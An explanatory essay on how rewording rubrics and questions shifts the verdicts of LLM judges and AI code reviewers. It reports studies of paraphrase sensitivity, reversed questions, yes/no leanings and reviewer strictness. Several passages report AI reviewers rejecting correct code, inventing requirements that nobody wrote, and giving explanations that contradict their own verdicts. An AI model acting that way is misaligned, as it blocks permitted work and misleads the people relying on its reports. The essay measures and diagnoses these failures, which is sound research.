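This is the same problem as with DeepSeek. The harness didn't let the developers set the temperature, and it sent the items in batches of fifty. Either could explain the extra inconsistency. The reviewer also didn't open files or run code in the harness run, so the result can't show how sensitive a real agent reviewer is to wording. It does show that a figure measured through a direct connection may not hold for the same model inside a product.

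### Five rubrics for one answer

JudgeSense compares two short instructions at a time. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested longer rubrics. They took published judging prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each. They then ran all five versions on five models at a temperature close to zero, using the same conversations, summaries and answers to questions from 12 datasets.

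They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. When the prompt stayed the same for five runs, kappa was 0.89. Across the five rewordings it was much lower, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its text gives 0.24, while its breakdown by model and type of judgment averages 0.40. Ten people who graded 650 items under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but the human figures are normalized to a range of 0 to 1, so they may not be directly comparable with the models'.

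Agreement was higher for concrete criteria. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the judge decided whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, and 0.26 when it decided whether a reply in a conversation had "quality". This fits the coupon example, where "meets the written requirement" leaves much less to interpretation than "it works".

The yes-or-no verdicts had a low kappa, but the original prompt's verdict matched the majority of the five versions 94.7% of the time. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most replies get the same verdict, as happened with Shergadwala's headlines. The 94.7% is slightly inflated because the original prompt is one of the five votes. If all five verdicts were coin flips, it would still match the majority 69% of the time. Even so, a single wording of a yes-or-no standard usually seems to give the same verdict as its paraphrases. On the wider scales, the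 original prompt matched a majority only 44.0% of the time, partly because no score won more than half of the five votes in 41% of cases.

Rewording the standard barely changed how well the scores tracked human ratings overall. On three datasets with public human scores, the best wording's correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. Overall figures like these can hide individual flips, as Yorke's totals did. The effect on rankings varied more. When judges graded four models on whether their answers to factual questions were correct, the ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, but on one set of conversations it never changed.

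### Voting across wordings

As a remedy, Subasic and colleagues propose running all five wordings and accepting a score only if more than half agree on it. This method's correlation with human ratings was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55 on the three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for a simple average of the five scores.

Some of that gain probably comes from leaving out hard cases. Another version of the method used the judge's average score when there was no majority, so every case counted. Its correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, worse than the simple average on two of the three datasets. Leaving out cases is acceptable when the goal is to compare models, but a team has to decide on each code change. Five votes on a yes-or-no standard always produce a majority, but the team can still use the size of that majority. A 3–2 vote is a reason to send the artifact to a person or to look at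 the standard again.

Five wordings also cost five times as much as one. To reduce this, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the majority, and ran the other wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. They report an average of 1.99 calls instead of five:

0.6942 × 1 + 0.3058 × 4.247 ≈ 1.99

Here 0.6942 is the share of stable verdicts that the classifier recognizes as stable, and 4.247 is the average number of calls when it triggers more votes. The calculation uses 0.6942 as the share of all verdicts that need only one call, which would be right only if every verdict were stable. On the wider scales, the original prompt matched the majority 44% of the time. With that figure and the classifier's 15% rate of missing unstable verdicts, about 39% of cases would stop after one call and the average would be about three calls, a saving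 of about 40% rather than 60%. Missed cases also matter more in acceptance than in a benchmark, because each one is decided by a verdict that a vote across the other wordings would have overturned.

The experiment doesn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so the benefit could come from repeated judging. At a temperature near zero, though, repeated runs of one prompt give nearly identical results, so they can't correct many errors.

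Another option is to use several different models. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges on policy rewrites that people had certified as equivalent. For any two judges, less than 20% of the items that flipped for at least one flipped for both, so a vote among different judges should cancel many flips. But Subasic and colleagues got more reliable scores by combining wordings than by combining models, so it's unclear which is the better use of extra calls.

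Voting assumes that all the wordings express one standard. If they don't, the majority verdict belongs to a mixture of standards that nobody wrote.

### Are two wordings ever fully equivalent?

"Factually correct" and "accurate" are similar standards, but a statement can meet one and not the other. "Pi is 3.14" is accurate to two decimal places but strictly false. "Mount Everest is more than 5,000 meters high" is factually correct, but few people would call it an accurate description of a mountain over 8,800 meters high. A judge that answers differently about such statements under the two wordings may simply be reading carefully.

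Small differences in meaning between two wordings don't matter for most statements, but they do matter on borderline cases, which are also where a judge is most likely to flip for no good reason. A flip alone doesn't show whether the judge responded to a difference in meaning or was just inconsistent. JudgeSense's developers checked that both wordings in each pair asked for the same set of answers and that neither reversed the question, but no person or independent model rated whether they meant the same thing. The developers treat equivalence as an assumption, so the 0.057 loss on factuality may include some legitimate changes of verdict.

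Subasic and colleagues checked whether their rewordings kept the same meaning. A program that compares the meaning of texts gave them an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, but this is weak evidence because such a program can miss the difference between "must" and "should". Similarity also didn't predict whether judges agreed across two wordings (correlation −0.11). Human raters, asked whether two prompts required the same task, gave an average of 76 out of 100, which is high but short of full equivalence.

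In one of the paper's pairs, the original standard is that a reply is understandable, and the rewording is that it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A rater might hesitate over this pair because a dense legal paragraph could be understandable without being easy. The paper discusses a related idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, that listeners assume a speaker has a reason for every extra word. Adding "easy" suggests that ease is in doubt, which could make the judge stricter.

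A stronger check is to have people apply both wordings to the same artifacts. Subasic and colleagues cite an older study in which annotators confirmed that two sets of guidelines described the same task, yet their agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72 when the guidelines were paraphrased. If careful people also change some of their answers, part of an AI judge's sensitivity presumably comes from the wording itself. Two wordings could then count as equivalent for a given kind of artifact if careful readers using different wordings disagree no more than readers using the same one. Under this definition, "factually correct" and "accurate" could be equivalent for statements about history but not for measurements.

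### When only the layout or the grammar changes

Some edits leave much less room for a difference in meaning, such as reversing the scale so that 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "poor", then converting the scores back. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* with seven judges on five benchmarks, and repeated the normal prompt for comparison. Reversing the scale lowered agreement more than rerunning the normal prompt did in 34 of 35 judge-benchmark combinations, and the extra drop was more than 0.02 in 30 of them.

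The results for summaries also show why the repeat is necessary. Gemma 4 31B gave the same score on 97.7% of repeats and GPT-5.4 on 86.2%. When the numbering was reversed, those figures fell to 80.8% and 81.9%, so the reversal lowered Gemma's consistency about four times as much. Without the repeat, the two models would have seemed about equally affected. A scale with 1 at the top is unusual for quality ratings, and people might make mistakes with it too. It's common for severity, though, so a team that numbers its most serious faults 1 should check that its judge follows the numbering.

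The order in which a rubric lists its score levels also affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated five levels so that each appeared equally often in every position, which means an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last-listed level 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. Averaging scores over the rotations, instead of always listing the levels from 1 to 5, changed which of four answers scored highest for 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because averages can separate answers that had the same whole-number score.

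Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over shuffled orders also helped. For the judges that benefited, averaging three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as averaging ten. Running one fixed order ten times produced only 8% of the improvement, which suggests that varying the prompt helps in a way that repeating it at temperature zero doesn't.

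A third kind of rewording changes only the grammar. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for a counselor's replies both as plain requirements and as negated sentences with the same meaning. Six low-cost judges changed 12.1% of their verdicts between the two forms in English and 14.1% in Korean. Between rules written with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice…") and with an exception ("this does not apply if…"), they changed 11.0% in English and 14.9% in Korean. None of these figures subtracts the disagreement found when judges see the same wording twice. The condition and exception results are also less certain, because judges could answer "not applicable" as well as "met" or "violated", and when a client has asked for advice, either "not applicable" or "met" might seem reasonable.

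In one case, the negated wording almost certainly caused the verdict to flip. A Korean criterion required that the counselor not finish the last turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but still returned "violated". On a set of constructed cases, a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed none of its verdicts between the plain and negated criteria in English, and 3.5% in Korean. Its size may not be the reason, because it ran with more reasoning than the other judges and Claude models had drafted all the materials without human review. For the smaller judges at least, rewriting "do not finish without a summary" as "finish with a summary" is an easy precaution.

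### Changing the answer and keeping the rubric

None of these experiments would detect a judge that approves everything, but tests that damage the work and keep the standard the same can. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers that a judge had already scored on two rubric-based benchmarks, HealthBench for medical questions and WildBench for general ones. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others, or added irrelevant ones, and had the judge score the answers again.

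Scores fell sharply when edits reversed the meaning of sentences. They fell much less when edits added irrelevant text, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to change before a score dropped by even a quarter. A rubric that lists the facts an answer must contain gives a judge no reason to deduct points for padding, so the criteria may be as much at fault as the judge. Similarly, a code reviewer whose standard requires a working feature and passing tests could approve a change that also contains hundreds of unrelated lines, and it would probably do so under every paraphrase of that standard.

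## Asking whether work is acceptable or whether it is faulty

A reversed question asks for the opposite of the original, so a consistent judge has to change its answer in order to keep its decision. The simplest pair is "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this unacceptable?". When a judge answers both about the same artifact, in separate runs, there are four possible pairs of answers:

| "Is this acceptable?" | "Is this unacceptable?" | What the judge decided |
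|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Approve both times |
| No | Yes | Reject both times |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction: approve under the positive question, reject under the negative one |
| No | No | Contradiction: reject under the positive question, approve under the negative one |

Let YN, NY, YY and NN be the shares of artifacts that get each pair, with the answer to the positive question first. "Yes" means approve under the positive question and "no" means approve under the negative one, so the approval rates are:

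A(positive) = YN + YY

A(negative) = YN + NN

YN cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

A(positive) − A(negative) = YY − NN

The share of contradictions is the sum, YY + NN, which can be much larger than the difference between the two approval rates. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 artifacts under both questions. It approves 60% both times, rejects 34% both times, says yes to both questions on 2% and says no to both on 4%. Its approval rate is 62% under the positive question and 64% under the negative one. The choice of question decides the outcome for 60 artifacts, but a team that compared only the approval rates would think it hardly mattered.

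Which question leads to more approvals depends on whether the judge tends to answer yes or no. A judge that tends to say yes approves more work when asked whether it is acceptable than when asked whether it is faulty, and a judge that tends to say no does the opposite.

Some contradictions occur only because a judge can give different verdicts on the same work when asked twice. If a judge approves an artifact with probability p whichever question it gets, it will say yes to both questions with probability p(1 − p) and no to both with probability (1 − p)p. These probabilities are equal and add up to at most 50%. So if one kind of contradiction is clearly more common than the other, or the total is well above 50%, the question must be affecting the verdict.

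### Fourteen judges on four tasks

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues gave reversed questions to 14 judges. The judges decided whether answers were truthful (1,000 items), whether comments were toxic (1,000), whether sentences were grammatical (1,000), and whether a chatbot's response gave concrete help toward a prohibited goal (300). Each judge wrote a one-sentence reason and then answered "yes" or "no", at temperature zero where the model supported it.

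Their inconsistency measure is YY + NN. They also report a yes-saying score, which is the share of "yes" among all answers minus 50%. This works out to (YY − NN) / 2, or half the difference between the two approval rates, so the two published figures together give the approximate share of each contradiction:

| Judge | Average inconsistency | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | 32% | 32% |
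| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | 11% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.61% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The last two columns don't add up exactly to the first because they weight every item equally, while the average weights the four tasks equally. The weighting also affects which model ranks first. GPT-5-mini has the lowest average, but GPT-5 gave contradictory answers on fewer items overall (about 4.7% against 5.5%). GPT-5's average is higher because it did worse on the small set of prohibited goals.

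Two small models contradicted themselves more than 50% of the time on average, which is worse than flipping a coin for each answer. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer to "is it grammatically correct?" and "is it grammatically incorrect?" for 91.55% of sentences. Its yes-saying score was almost zero, so it would look unbiased on that score alone. The large models did much better, but a larger model wasn't always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 26.42%, compared with 16.69% for the 7B version, mainly because the 14B model contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items.

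All four Llama models leaned toward answering yes, all four OpenAI models leaned toward no, and the Qwen models were split. For most of the large models, the leaning was small. GPT-5's score of −1.38 points means it approved work about 2.8 points more often when asked whether the work was faulty than when asked whether it was acceptable.

Hwang and colleagues measured repeat disagreement only for GPT-5-mini, whose answers varied on 0.8% of items over three identical runs. About 4.9 of its 5.69 percentage points therefore come from reversing the question. The split is unknown for the other 13 judges. GPT-5's leaning toward no is probably real, since random inconsistency wouldn't make it answer no to both questions nearly four times as often as yes to both. But GPT-4o's shares of double noes and double yeses are close, so most of its 7% could in principle be random inconsistency.

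The questions also aren't always exact opposites. For prohibited goals, one version asked whether the response provided "actionable, concrete guidance" and the other asked whether it avoided such guidance. GPT-5 said yes to both about a description of a violent video game, explaining first that the response listed specific design elements and then that it contained no concrete steps. Those answers contradict each other, but a vague word like "concrete" makes such contradictions more likely.

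### Newer models and the meaning of "no"

The truthfulness prompt had a different problem. It asked whether the answer was "not truthful", so an English speaker who thought the answer was false could reply either "yes, it's not truthful" or "no, it's not".

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave short moral stories in six languages to eight models, including GPT-6.1 sol and Claude Opus 5. The models had to answer a question about each story with a sentence starting with yes or no, and another model read the whole sentence. After a plain question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the first word conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies. After "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", it conflicted in 31.3%. The exact negative phrasing also mattered. In English, "yes" almost always affirmed the word in the question after "Don't you think…?", but usually denied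 it after "Do you not agree…?".

So some of the contradictions that Hwang and colleagues found in judgments of truthfulness may be consistent verdicts expressed with an ambiguous word. Asking "Is the answer false?" would avoid this. Another solution is to have the judge choose between full statements, such as "I support what Elsa did" and "I oppose what Elsa did". When models chose between statements, their judgments under plain and negative questions had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.73 when they answered yes or no.

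All eight models leaned toward "no" in every language, even with plain questions. Their average score was −11 points on the same scale as the yes-saying score above, which is a 22-point difference between the two versions of a question. GPT-6.1 sol scored −5 and Opus 5 scored −10. These leans are much larger than GPT-5's −1.38, but the questions asked whether an act was "right" or "wrong", and an ordinary act may be neither, so a model can honestly answer no to both.

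Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma, or whether they opposed it. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same action 91 percentage points less often when asked whether it approved than when asked whether it opposed. Huang also switched the order of "yes" and "no", and found that about 70 of the 91 points came from a bias toward the word "no" and 21 from a bias toward the option listed last. Letting the model reason first removed most of the gap.

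A judge can also pass a test of reversed questions and still have a leaning. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a gap of only 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned toward whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Presumably a leaning toward the word "no" had offset this one.

These leanings showed up mainly on moral dilemmas where a model had no strong preference, and such dilemmas have no written standard to settle them. I therefore expect smaller effects on a code change with a clear requirement, though neither study tested one. A model's leaning can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward yes on the dilemmas and toward no on the short stories.

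A team can ask both questions, approve or reject work only when the two decisions agree, and send the rest to a person. At GPT-5's rate of contradiction, a person would review about 47 of every 1,000 artifacts. This method requires twice as many calls, and it won't catch mistakes that the judge makes under both questions.

### A score of zero on *Framing QA*

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 594 texts in law, finance and medicine. None of the models answered every yes-or-no version of the question correctly for even one text. For a request for help with suing a store that has closed, the versions include "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The result needs careful interpretation because other versions name a wrong category or add a premise that points toward one.

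However, each text had about 63 versions. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every version right for only about 4% of texts. The models here were right on just 52 to 61% of questions, where guessing gives 50%, so a score near zero is expected. Their low accuracy is more informative than that score. Most of the models did better when the right answer was yes, which suggests they lean toward answering yes.

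*Framing QA* also provides little evidence about the strongest current judges. All nine judges it tested were open models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Psychologists call effects like these *framing*, a term that comes from experiments on people. In the best-known one, Tversky and Kahneman (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981) told students about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the students were told that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. In a second group, 22% chose the same program when told that 400 people would die under it.

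Both groups were asked which program they favored, so the question wasn't reversed. Only the description of the outcomes changed. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in some language models, but a judge that approves or rejects an artifact isn't choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble.

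Shafir's *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) seems closer to the question of acceptance. People had to decide a custody case between an average parent and one with marked strengths and weaknesses. When asked whom to award custody, 64% picked the second parent, and when asked whom to deny it, 55% picked that same parent. Shafir argued that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, which would explain why a judge might be harsher when asked about faults. But the finding hasn't held up well. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021). Two problems gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect.

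Research on questionnaires offers a better comparison. For a 1941 article, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. As Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow them but only 54% would forbid them. If everyone else favored permitting the speeches, support was 25% under one question and 46% under the other, so people who would answer no to both questions would have outnumbered those who would answer yes to both by 21 percentage points. Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) attributes such gaps to how people translate an attitude into an answer. Two people with similar attitudes may choose different words. That resembles what Huang and colleagues found in models.

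Psychologists have also studied yes-saying. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, describes an early account of it as a tendency for people to agree with statements they don't know how to answer. Models don't reliably show it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that they leaned toward "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Human research is therefore useful for designing tests, but not for predicting which way a given judge will lean. The tests are also easier to run on a judge, which can answer each question in a fresh run with no memory of the other. Rugg had to compare two groups because a person who hears both questions may notice the connection.

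### "Find the problems" is a different task

"Find the problems in this" calls for a list rather than a decision, presupposes that there are problems, and sets no limit on what counts as one, so it is not the reverse of "Is this acceptable?"

The coupon function meets its written requirement, but a judge told to find problems could correctly list several. If a program then rejects any code with a listed problem, the team has switched to the standard "no problems can be found".

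The team could restore the original standard by limiting the request: "List each sentence of the written requirement that the code violates, and reject the code if there are any." This is logically equivalent to "approve the code if it meets the written requirement". It may still change some verdicts, because the judge must check each sentence of the requirement before deciding, and prompts that ask for explanations and fixes add more such work. An experimenter who compares "Is this acceptable?" with an unlimited "find the problems" can't tell whether extra rejections come from a closer search or a stricter standard.

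## How review instructions make a code reviewer stricter

A code reviewer may reject more work after its instructions change because it finds more real bugs or because it is harder to satisfy. The approval rate alone doesn't show which. An experimenter has to give the reviewer both correct and faulty code, then measure H, the share of correct code it approves, and F, the share of faulty code it approves. The false rejection rate is 1 − H, and the false acceptance rate is F.

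### Separating strictness from the ability to spot faults

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, turns H and F into one number for each explanation. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how sound each program is. Correct programs look sounder on average, but some look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer sets a threshold and approves every program above it. Raising the threshold reduces approvals of both faulty and correct code.

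d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 2.3% about −2. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and faulty code, which is zero for a reviewer that can't tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the line. It is zero when the line lies halfway between the two averages, positive for a strict reviewer and negative for a lenient one.

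For example, a reviewer that approves 84% of correct code and 16% of faulty code has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. One that approves 50% of correct code and 2.3% of faulty code also has a d′ of 2, but its c is 1. On equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, although both are equally good at telling correct code from faulty code.

Models with similar accuracy can also behave very differently. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two small models that had to decide whether a request called for a tool. Their accuracies were 65% and 64%, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. The model that rarely used the tool should use it more often, and the other should use it less.

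If new instructions only make a reviewer stricter, the criterion (c) should rise while sensitivity (d′) stays about the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with prompt changes meant to bias a model's answers. In the 14 comparisons where neither prompt made the model give one answer almost every time, c moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three.

The formulas assume that impressions of correct and faulty code are equally spread out. This may not hold for a language model, so small differences in d′ don't mean much.

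### Adding an explanation and a fix to the same question

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each of the more than 700 tasks came with a requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge the programs by reading them, without running tests.

All three prompts included the same yes-or-no question of whether the code meets the requirement. The first contained only that question. The second added a request for an explanation, and the third added requests for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. The additions don't change what the code must do, so a reviewer that applied only the stated requirement would give the same verdicts under all three prompts.

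The table below gives the error rates on HumanEval, which has 164 tasks. Each cell lists the result for the question alone, then with an explanation, then with an explanation and a fix. Both c and d′ are calculated from the two error rates.

| Model | False rejections (%) | False acceptances (%) | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0 → 0 | 0.67 → 1.48 → 1.68 | 2.6 → 2.5 → 2.1 |
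| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 | 0.67 → 0.92 → 1.07 | 2.6 → 2.7 → 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 | 0.36 → 0.36 → 0.59 | 2.0 → 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 | 0.57 → 0.28 → 0.81 | 1.9 → 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 | 0.57 → 1.30 → 1.27 | 0.8 → 0.4 → 0.5 |

GPT-4o changed the most. When asked only the question, it rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs and approved 4 buggy ones. When it also had to explain and fix, it rejected 120 correct programs and approved no buggy ones. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none.

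Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from exactly the same error rates as GPT-4o on HumanEval, and its results show how the arithmetic works. With the question alone, H is 73.8% and F is 2.44%, so z(H) is 0.64 and z(F) is −1.97:

d′ = 0.64 + 1.97 ≈ 2.6

c = −(0.64 − 1.97) / 2 ≈ 0.67

With an explanation and a fix, H is 64.0% and F is 0.61%, so z(H) is 0.36 and z(F) is −2.51:

d′ = 0.36 + 2.51 ≈ 2.9

c = −(0.36 − 2.51) / 2 ≈ 1.07

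Claude clearly became stricter, but it's doubtful that it got better at spotting bugs. The new F of 0.61% is one accepted bug out of 164. If Claude had accepted two, d′ would have been 2.6, the same as for the question alone. GPT-4o's d′ is even less certain because the model accepted no bugs, and z(0) is minus infinity. The table uses a common correction, described in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), that counts zero errors as half an error.

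Asking for a fix raised false rejections for all five models on all three benchmarks. Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects and did not always make the reviewer stricter. Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its answer, with fewer false rejections on every benchmark and twice as many false acceptances on HumanEval. It became stricter only when it also had to supply a fix.

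Jin and Chen ran the full prompt a second time as a baseline for a later experiment, though they didn't measure repeat disagreement. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false rejection rate went from 73.2% in the first run to 70.7% in the second, Claude's from 36.0% to 46.0%, and Gemini's from 34.1% to 25.0%. Gemini's apparent increase in strictness disappears in the second run. Claude's remains, with a c of about 0.99, but its d′ drops to about 2.2, which is another reason to doubt that its ability to find bugs improved. GPT-4o's large shift is much greater than the variation between runs.

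Each request also had only one phrasing, so the size of the effect could depend on the exact words. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a richer prompt might suggest different review criteria, such as good coding practice, even though the requirement is unchanged. If so, part of the shift would be a response to those implied criteria.

### What the models objected to in correct code

In the full prompt, the model has to answer yes or no before it writes the explanation and the fix. Writing them can't affect the verdict, so the verdict must change because the model has already read the requests for them. One possible reason is that both requests apply only if the answer is no, which could suggest that a fault is expected.

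The order may also explain why some explanations didn't support their verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation agreed with its verdict. GPT-4o's own explanations contradicted its verdicts 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it had answered "no" and then described the code as correct. Gemini mostly made the opposite mistake, answering "yes" and then describing a fault.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint:

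| Complaint about correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong, often without an example that would prove it | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that isn't in the specification | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "at most" | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |

Complaints about style or speed were rare. The most common complaints were mistakes about what the code does, which a clearer standard may not prevent. Invented requirements are more relevant to wording, because the model may have interpreted the code correctly and then applied a standard that nobody wrote, as with repeat use in the coupon example.

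Jin and Chen suggest making reviewers quote the part of the requirement that the code violates and give an input on which the code fails. Reviewers can't quote a requirement they invented, and running the code on the input should expose a false claim about its logic.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) tested two prompts meant to keep the model focused on the requirement. The first has the model list what the code must do, then check each item. The second has it describe the required and actual behavior separately, then compare them. GPT-4o approved 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs with the plain question, 72.0% with the first prompt, and 85.4% with the second. But the test contained only correct code, so the new prompts may have made GPT-4o more accurate or just more lenient.

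### Testing the fix before accepting the rejection

A proposed fix makes it possible to check a rejection. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original program and the model's fixed version. It uses the benchmark's own tests and extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four main outcomes:

- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to approve.
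- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken working code, and the filter also approves the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and gives the model up to two more attempts. The rejection stands if that doesn't settle the matter.

The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases because some buggy programs passed the tests. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the increase was 1.8 percentage points.

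For Claude on HumanEval, the filter cut false rejections from 46.0% to 8.7% and raised false acceptances from 1.9% to 3.1%. As a result, c fell from about 0.99 to 0.25, and d′ rose from about 2.2 to 3.2. Unlike the request for a fix, the filter makes the whole system better at telling correct code from buggy code, because running the programs provides new information.

However, the benchmark's tests are close to an answer key, and a team with tests that good has less need for a judge to assess whether the code works. Without them, the filter would depend on tests written by a model, which can also reject correct code. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written test suites accepted only 4 to 44% of correct solutions. Newer models haven't solved this. In *VerifierBench* (2026), checking programs written by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 valid cases, about 35%.

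*Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports that discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution reduced false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less. This leaves fewer suites and requires at least one solution that the team knows is correct.

### Whether newer reviewers are too strict

All five models in Jin and Chen's experiment are old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the three-prompt comparison on current ones. Newer studies cover related changes, and one found the opposite pattern of errors.

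In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework. The reviewers could open files and run their own tests. Under their instructions, they could reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, while remarks on style, speed or complexity counted as feedback. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers wrongly rejected 6 to 20% of the correct changes and approved 45 to 78% of the faulty ones.

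Shen and colleagues kept the instructions the same throughout, so their results can't show whether the restrictive instructions caused the low rate of false rejections. The faulty changes were much harder to recognize than ordinary bugs, since every one had passed the original benchmark's tests and most failed only a stronger set. For 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the stronger tests may check for something that the task description doesn't require, so some of the "false" acceptances may be correct.

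The experiment varied how much work the model did before answering. At low effort, Opus 5.5 approved 33 of 35 correct changes and 37 of 55 faulty ones, for a d′ of about 1.1. At high effort, it approved the same number of correct changes but only 25 faulty ones, and d′ rose to about 1.7. With more effort, the model therefore caught more faults without rejecting more correct changes, whereas the request for a fix in Jin and Chen's study mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other.

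Instructions can also encourage more checking. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues tested review agents on bugs that programmers had confirmed and fixed. Prompts that nudged the agents to explore the code more improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and increased the cost by 10%. But the benchmark measures only whether an agent reports the known bug and doesn't count false alarms, so the gain could come from better detection or from a greater readiness to report problems.

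Some newer models become stricter for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements. They kept each recommendation and its evidence the same but varied the accompanying account of how another AI had checked the recommendation. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors whichever account they read. But in the most affected model, false rejections rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most detailed one. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed.

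These results suggest that excessive strictness isn't a fixed property of AI reviewers. A team would have to measure both errors for its own model and instructions, on work similar to its own.

### Softer rubrics at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had to deal with overly strict judges in a working product. The judges check AI responses for problems such as factual errors, excessive praise or a failure to notice a student in distress. They flag responses for analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change, but don't block any. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the flags were useless. A second model reviewed 140,000 flagged failures and did not confirm the problem in 94% of them.

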